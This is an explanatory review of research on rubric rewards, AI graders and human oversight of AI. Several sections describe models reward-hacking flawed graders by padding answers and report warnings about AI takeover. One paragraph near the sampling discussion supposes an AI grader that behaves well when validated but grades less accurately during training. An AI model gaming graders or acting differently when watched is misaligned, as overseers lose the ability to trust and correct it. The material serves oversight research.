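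Dropping criteria at random changes how much the reward varies, but on average it still favours the same answers. Suppose one answer beats the others because it meets a single 10-point criterion, and another because it meets ten 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both answers keep an average advantage of 5 points. The first answer's advantage is either 10 or 0, while the second's is nearly always between 2 and 8. The model is therefore rewarded more consistently for writing answers that are better in many ways than for exploiting one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as the idea behind the method but don't claim to have proven that it explains their results.

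They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on two benchmarks with different rubrics, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger grader. These are its scores for the largest model:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
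|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. By step 600, the ordinary model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, while the model trained with half the criteria dropped had fallen 16.4. By then, all the ordinary model's answers ran to the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak, around step 200, would have given a better model than dropout produced later, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

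Dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. An existing alternative, which gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate a prompt's answers, did even worse.

The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues trained most versions only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% on HealthBench-Hard, and their headline gain of 3 points comes from comparing that run with the 23.2% scored without dropout. The other run averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing, although it also comes from a single run.

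Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and field. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the medical model that Yang and colleagues trained twice, and in the other pair of runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

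Claude Sonnet 4.6 used rubrics throughout, so these results show that dropout limits how much models exploit grader errors, but not whether people would prefer the answers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

The remaining remedy is to find a rubric's gaps before the model exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several AI agents. One agent writes a deliberately bad answer designed to meet every criterion. If a grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious flaw, another agent revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

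In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric checks the location too.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking agent only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers, perhaps because some of the flaws it imagined weren't real and the revisions penalised good answers. On one group of tests, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

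The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday prompts, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Those rubrics led on every measure that adjusts for length or formatting, which suggests that the models didn't score higher just by writing more. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking because the researchers, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, didn't track undeserved credit during training.

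RubricArmor uses no experts, so a flaw that none of its agents detects stays in the rubric. But an expert could easily take the judge's place. If an endocrinologist sees an insulin plan that meets all her criteria but would still harm the patient, she can add that specific failure to the rubric. Reading a few such plans before training would take her far less time than grading the model's answers during training.

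### Whether stronger models will game their graders more

The models in these experiments were small, and padding answers with disclaimers to earn extra reward is fairly harmless. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, fears much worse from stronger models. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

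Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards models for getting high scores, not for wanting to help people, and that models are learning to game the process (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). Christiano also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

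The rubric experiments support only the claim that models trained against a flawed grader learn to exploit its flaws. They provide no evidence that a model would go on to seek power.

Some evidence about the strongest models is more encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Reward-Hacking* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, describes a public tracker from the security startup Gray Swan on which some models cheat much less often than their competitors. Developers can apparently reduce cheating once they know how to detect it. However, an answer that is three times too long and full of unnecessary disclaimers breaks no rules, so a test for cheating would probably miss it.

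## AI graders: accuracy against experts, bias and cost

In the rubric experiments, the weaker grader gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger one, so developers have good reason to test a grader before training a model on its verdicts. The usual test compares the grader's verdicts with experts' on the same outputs, but a grader can do well on that test and still be a poor source of rewards.

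### How developers build and validate a grader

The simplest AI grader is an ordinary language model prompted with the task, the output and the criteria. It returns a verdict on each criterion or picks the better of two outputs. Some developers also fine-tune the model on experts' grades, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs.

Spreadsheets and slide decks need a more elaborate grader. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, uses one that opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to inspect formulas. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which avoids having a Google model grade Google's Gemini. The grader doesn't see the files the work was based on, because each criterion already states the expected value or property.

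To validate the grader, three experts independently graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. The grader agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with one another on 99.8%, so Singh and colleagues describe the grader as reaching 96.4% of human agreement. But the grader disagreed with experts on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% on which the experts disagreed with one another.

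The grader also leaned towards passing work, as it passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed but failed only 2.1% of those that most experts passed. It wrongly passed some work that mentioned the right value but settled on a different one. The average task has 71 criteria, so the grader's overall error rate would produce nearly three wrong verdicts per task. The study covered mostly high-weight criteria, and the rate may differ for the rest.

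This is still a very good result, probably largely because of the criteria. Most of them are about whether a specific number, field or format is present, so graders have little to disagree about.

Developers can screen out bad AI graders before paying any experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five graders for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They checked for missing or constant scores, bias towards related models, and conclusions that changed with the choice of grader. One grader kept reporting hallucinations that no other grader found. DeShong and colleagues point out that graders that pass all these checks may still share a bias that only experts can reveal. No expert had yet graded their model's answers.

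### Agreeing with experts who disagree

Researchers often justify an AI grader by showing that it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For example, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), one grader had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' combined verdict, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The paper cites this agreement as support for using its graders at scale.

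A grader can pass this test by sharing the experts' mistakes. Suppose each physician independently gives the profession's usual verdict 80% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. Two physicians then agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. A grader that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each physician 80% of the time, which is more often than physicians agree with each other. This holds even if the usual verdict is wrong on a fifth of the items. The grader has less random error than a physician but the same systematic error.

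Something like this may explain a result from Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, a project that trains open medical models. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, scored 0.698 on macro-F1 against physicians' verdicts on the 29,511 HealthBench cases they had judged. Physicians scored 0.672 against colleagues who had judged the same case.

That sounds like a grader that could replace a physician. But the choice of grader had a large effect on the HealthBench scores of a single model, gpt-oss-120B:

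| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard cases | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own test) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma's scores differ from GPT-4.1's by about 7 to 12 points on the full benchmark and the hard cases, and Qwen's differ by up to 27. OpenAI graded a separate set of answers from the same model, which could explain some of these differences. But Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers and still differed by 9 points on the full benchmark and 16 on the hard cases.

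The physicians' verdicts cover only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. The full benchmark has more than 48,000 criteria, nearly all written for a particular conversation. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the conversation-specific ones, so its score of 0.698 is poor evidence of how accurately it applies most of the criteria.

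Adding 7 points to every answer's score would not affect training, but a grader that is lenient on one kind of criterion and strict on another can change which answer scores higher.

Matching experts is even weaker evidence of an AI grader's accuracy when the experts barely agree with one another. In a separate test, clinicians compared pairs of medical answers, and their kappa with one another on safety was 0.306. Gemma's kappa with them was 0.311 on pairs where the clinicians agreed about safety, but 0.204 against all the individual reviews. EuroExec's AI grader also agreed with business experts more than they agreed with one another, but its scores exaggerated the differences between models.

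A more capable model is not always a better grader. On pairs where the clinicians and the grader each chose a winner, Gemma agreed with the clinicians 86% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, agreed 74% of the time. Both graded without a reasoning step, which may have lowered Sol's agreement.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

A developer could combine several graders to reduce errors if the graders made independent mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether they do, using 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human labels. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. One might expect such different designs to make different mistakes.

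The AI graders mostly made mistakes on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of the most confident mistakes made by Jev, one of the decision models, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models had given the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if the mistakes had been independent. Majority votes never did significantly better than the best single grader.

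"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and on most of these items the human raters also disagreed with one another. Some of the shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. That explanation is less convincing for a set of essays by English learners, where 36% of the human raters' marks were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% for Jev and each of the three language models. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human marks far more often, so AI graders don't have to be this harsh.

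*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that its AI graders agreed with people about answers to riddles about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79–0.81, against 0.80 between people), but the graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. When two graders disagreed, the people were 8.4 times as likely to disagree too, so a developer could use disagreement between graders to find answers that need a closer look.

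Rewriting the rubric until graders agree doesn't necessarily make them more accurate either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI graders apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses the graders disagreed about most to make them clearer.

On the news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha). Their agreement with experts did not detectably change (difference in Kendall's τ of −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

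As a control, Han and Kim also had Claude rewrite clauses that weren't especially contested. On the summaries, this hardly changed how much the graders agreed with one another. But on all three datasets, the graders agreed with people slightly more after this rewrite than after the targeted one, though the differences could be chance.

A model that rewrites an unclear clause has to pick one reading without knowing which the experts had in mind. For example, "complete" could mean covering every event in an article or only the main ones. Either definition will make graders more consistent, even if it isn't the one the experts meant. A developer can use the graders' disagreements to find unclear clauses, but an expert should decide what those clauses mean.

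AI graders also make simple mistakes on clearly worded criteria. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response that consisted entirely of questions and correctly explained that it should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. A developer who used only the verdict would have rewarded the response.

### Length, authorship and order

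A grader's mistakes do more harm in training when they favour something the model can easily produce, such as a longer answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was as large as 3 places.

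Longer answers may be more complete, and physicians had not finished reviewing these answers, so the study can't separate a bias towards length from a correct preference for thoroughness. This distinction can change how much a model appears to improve. In *MeditronFO*, all six fine-tuned models scored higher on HealthBench than the models they started from, but they also wrote longer answers. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and added points at the same rate for shorter answers, about half of the total gain remained, and two of the six models scored lower than before fine-tuning.

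The same eight models also let Ansari and colleagues measure how much graders favour their own answers:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the grader that wrote the answer

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other graders rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is 2 places. Because all the graders rank the same answer, writing a good one does not in itself raise a model's self-preference. All eight graders favoured their own work, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol the largest, at 2.94.

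The graders showed this bias without knowing who had written the answers. Telling them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, and having them rank the answers without a rubric left it almost unchanged. Hiding names is therefore not much of a safeguard. A more likely explanation than loyalty is that a model grades answers by the same standards it follows when writing them.

Without physicians' verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right about its own answers and the other seven graders wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can check. On one set of coding problems, GPT-5 was 97% accurate at predicting whether code would pass each test. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to predict a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's code.

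That ratio may be partly due to GPT-5's mistakes being subtler than other models'. The cause hardly matters for training. A grader that is a copy of the model will tend to misread a problem the same way the model did, and reward the resulting answer.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalise faults were more affected than criteria that reward content. This is a problem for developers who want to discourage padding with heavier penalties, because a related grader is especially likely to miss the faults being penalised. A panel of graders from different companies reduced self-preference on the programmatically checked criteria but didn't eliminate it.

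The effect of answer order is easier to deal with. In the clinicians' test, reversing the order of the two answers changed Gemma's verdict on at least 8% of 576 pairs and the verdict of another open model, Nemotron-3.5, on at least 21%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ask for a verdict in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of requests, but each one costs little.

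### What a verdict costs

Rao and Callison-Burch recorded what each grader cost when judging one criterion at a time, except for Jev and the expert. Jev judges all of an output's criteria in one request, and the expert's price assumes $90 an hour and one minute per verdict.

| Grader | Price per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|
| Jev | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 |
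| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $12 |
| Expert | $1,500 |

Price did not reliably predict accuracy. In 27 comparisons with the three cheaper language models, Jev was significantly less accurate in four and significantly more accurate in four. In Han and Kim's experiment, 129,770 verdicts from a mix of large and small models cost $236.69, or about $1.80 per 1,000.

The training run described earlier, with 80,000 outputs, would need 1.6 million verdicts if each rubric had 20 criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna would provide them for about $600 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $20,000. Paying experts to spend an hour on each output would cost $7.2 million. The AI prices come from grading short texts, none much longer than a thousand words. Grading long reports would cost more, and using a grader that opens files and runs code would cost even more, but the AI prices would have to be hundreds of times higher to approach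 the experts' pay.

AI grading saves so much money that few developers will choose experts to grade everything. Developers can still pay experts to grade a small sample and use those grades to correct the AI grader.

### Correcting an average with a few expert verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, recommend it to companies that need to know whether an AI system is good enough to deploy. The AI grades every output, experts grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts, and the developer combines the results:

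estimate = AI's average over all outputs + average of (expert verdict − AI verdict) on the sample

Suppose the AI grader passes 70% of 1,000 outputs. On a random 100 of them, it passes 72 and experts pass 60. The grader's pass rate is 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%.

On average, the corrected pass rate equals the one experts would have found by grading everything, however biased the AI grader is. At an hour per output and $90 an hour, expert grading costs $9,000 instead of $90,000. The sample has to be random, because the correction will be too large if experts grade only the outputs they find suspicious.

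The estimate is more precise when the AI and the experts disagree less. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance when the experts grade a separate set of outputs, which is close enough here:

variance = variance of AI verdicts / number of AI verdicts + variance of (AI − expert) / number of expert verdicts

If the AI passes 14 of the 100 outputs that experts fail, and fails 2 that they pass, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The 100 expert verdicts alone would give about 10, so the AI's 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate only modestly. If the AI and the experts disagreed on 40 of the 100 outputs, but the AI still passed 72 and the experts 60, the margin would be about 12 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives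 an inaccurate grader less weight. It also sets a minimum of 15 expert-graded items, because the correction works poorly with very few.

The method corrects the average but not the reward for each output. In this example, the grader wrongly passes about 14 outputs in every 100, which would be roughly 126 of the 900 that no expert read, and the developer doesn't know which ones. Subtracting 12 points from every reward doesn't help, because the wrongly passed answers keep their advantage over other answers to the same prompt.

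The sample can help the developer correct the rewards if the wrong passes have something in common. If most of the 14 are unusually long, the developer can lower the reward for long answers or rewrite the grader's instructions, then test the change on a new sample. If they have nothing obvious in common, 14 examples are too few to train a better grader.

The correction also goes out of date. As the model learns what the grader wrongly accepts, the 12-point gap can widen to 20 or 30, and a developer who keeps subtracting 12 will overestimate the model. Experts therefore need to grade new samples as training continues. Even then, the correction doesn't remove mistakes the experts share, because it assumes their verdicts are correct.

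Having experts check a random sample of an AI grader's verdicts gives less protection if the grader can detect how its verdicts will be used and behaves differently as a result. It could agree with experts in an ordinary validation study and then grade less accurately during training. Experts would notice this only if their sample came from the training run.

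## Giving human raters AI help

A developer who doesn't fully trust an AI grader can use it to assist a human rater. The AI searches for sources, lists possible flaws or argues for a verdict, and the rater decides. The rater costs as much as before, so paying for one is worthwhile only if the rater and the AI together judge better than the AI would alone.

### Sandwiching

Testing this requires tasks that the raters can't judge well by themselves but someone else can. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, without consulting experts or their writing. When they are satisfied with the model's work, experts score it. The experiment is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts stand in for future experts, who may have to supervise models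 that know more than anyone.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment at Anthropic, which used questions with known answers in place of the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked before answering.

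| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They found it useful to ask about each possible answer separately, and to restart the chat so the model couldn't simply repeat an earlier mistake. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text.

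The experiment was very small. Each column comes from four people, because Bowman and colleagues dropped the best of five participants in each group for outperforming the model without help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which is impossible when raters' verdicts are the only check. Participants were also overconfident, and when the group's vote assigned 99% confidence to an answer to an exam question, that answer was right 81% of the time.

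Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did worse when they sent more than one message. Perhaps, then, they didn't gain much by cross-examining the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. (People may also have asked more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

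A rough calculation suggests that this strategy would be enough. With four choices per question, a person who scores 57.2% alone might know 43% of the answers and guess the others. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, where participants scored 76.8%, so checking quotations may have helped there. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories either.

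The strategy depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't. If the model were right 95% of the time, including on the questions she knows the answers to, her knowledge would raise the score by only about 2 points. An expert supervising a model that knows nearly everything she does would likewise add little.

### Help that didn't help

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on questions that few participants would know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right for three-quarters of the questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

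In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with an OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's initial answer every time would have given them 75%. Offering some participants a bonus based on how well an AI could imitate their questioning made no significant difference.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, those who had read the arguments for both answers were right significantly more often. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

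They also read the 72 conversations in which a person ended up right although the model was initially wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining several replies. In 20, the model changed to the right answer. Neither would happen with a model that made the same mistake consistently and defended it well.

The second study gave people internet access and more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The group with the list averaged 73%, compared with 74% for the group without it.

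Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. That group is too small to show that people do better without AI, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. But their scores provide no evidence that GPT-4's answers helped.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, a person might look up a statute cited in the AI's argument, find that it exists, and become surer of the conclusion without noticing that the statute doesn't apply. Participants who earned $15 for every correct answer also became more confident in the AI's wrong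 answers.

For every wrong answer, subject experts thought that at least one suggestion on the list would point a non-expert towards the truth. But they thought this of only about 40% of all the suggestions, and participants had no way to tell which ones to follow.

### An assistant that looks for faults

In that study, GPT-4 argued for its own answers. An assistant could instead look only for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an assistant of this kind that OpenAI trained for computer code. The raters were contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review a typical piece of code.

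Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that the locations of these mistakes were known. They tried to pick bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the code themselves. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the software libraries involved. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

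It also reported bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI could adjust how readily it complained by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + k × number of passages flagged

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints.

In another test, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were more thorough than the ones contractors wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT's did. The contractors improved the critiques mostly by removing false alarms. This helps in training, because false alarms lower the reward for good code, but it doesn't help with bugs that the critic misses.

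### When the AI is better than the person

CriticGPT's mixed result is typical of people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

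(A small correction adjusts for sample size.) A g of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. The same researchers have since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, which they describe in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, and its results are similar:

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
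| Person with AI against whichever is better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI help usually improves people's work, but on average the developer would get better results by using only the person or only the AI, whichever performs better alone. In the 2024 review, pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

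One experiment in the review shows both effects. It gave people the same kind of AI help with two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

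This counts against supervising expert-level models by giving raters an AI assistant. Grading also resembles the tasks on which human-AI combinations did worst, where people choose from a fixed set of options. In the 2024 review, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In the newer review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but not with outperforming the AI alone.

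The newer review also has weaknesses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so the −0.35 comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the evidence.

The 2026 review also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with AI agents that carry out social-science studies. When the agents did everything, 72% of studies had at least one critical failure. This fell to 16% when people had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed programs handled the data and statistics instead of AI-written code. The main comparison made both changes together, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to human approval. A smaller follow-up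 suggests that each change helped.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

An AI that is better than human raters overall may still be worse on some cases. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such cases in their fact-checking study with 475 crowdworkers and sentences written by Gemini. Their method, confidence-based routing, keeps the AI's verdict where the AI is confident and sends the other sentences to people. They tested it on 1,918 sentences, each of which three trained fact-checkers had already labelled accurate or inaccurate.

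The AI grader splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, picks out relevant quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times, and a program discards attempts that break the required format. The grader's final verdict is the majority verdict among the remaining attempts, and its confidence is the share of those attempts that agree. If 30 attempts remain and 18 of them end in a verdict of "accurate", the final verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.60.

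Over all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 0.62, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the vote was right 71.3% of the time. The improvement from sending those sentences to people is:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

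That comes to 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which raises the total from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The gain is modest but statistically significant, and people needed to rate only 15% of the sentences. In the earlier example of a training run with 80,000 outputs, sending 15% to one expert each at $90 an hour would cost about $1.1 million instead of $7.2 million. Having several experts vote on each output would cost several times as much.

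Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, and didn't test it on new ones. The true gain may therefore be smaller, although a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether AI help could make people better still on the 280 doubtful sentences. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using a different group of about 70 people for each. These are the individual raters' scores for three of the ten groups:

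| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people much more accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong, because they over-relied on it. Raters can agree with a finished argument without doing their own research. If they see only quotations, they still have to decide what the quotations show, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

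Routing also makes over-reliance more harmful, because it removes the sentences on which the AI is nearly always right. On the doubtful sentences that remain, showing everything gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, so the net gain was about 2.5 points. If the effects were the same size across all the sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, the net gain would be about 11 points. A developer who tested the assistant on ordinary cases could therefore choose the wrong form of help for the doubtful ones.

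Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw one complete AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Debate did not cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Raters scored 64.9%, slightly below those with no help, but the difference could be due to chance. They had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help and may have ignored the arguments. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides.

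These results don't rule out better forms of debate. As Recchia and colleagues point out, debate worked better than a single AI adviser in earlier experiments. But those experiments made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a much worse strategy than trusting a model that is usually right.

Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine forms tested, there was roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would do this well by luck, so Jain and colleagues had good reason to collect more ratings. In a larger round, majority votes by people who saw the quotations were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the routed total to 91.3%.

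### Why the help stopped working

Some of that improvement probably came from practice. Raters from all the earlier rounds could take part in the larger round, but the 89.3% for unassisted raters came from the first round. In a later round, when raters had more experience, Jain and colleagues ran assisted and unassisted groups at the same time. Routing scored 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so the benefit had almost disappeared.

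By then, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the doubtful ones. With practice, raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. But the AI's mistakes could still mislead them. Those who saw its reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, significantly worse than those with no help.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance on the AI. In a separate test, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong. Every form of help also slowed raters down, so a developer paying by the hour would get fewer verdicts for the same money.

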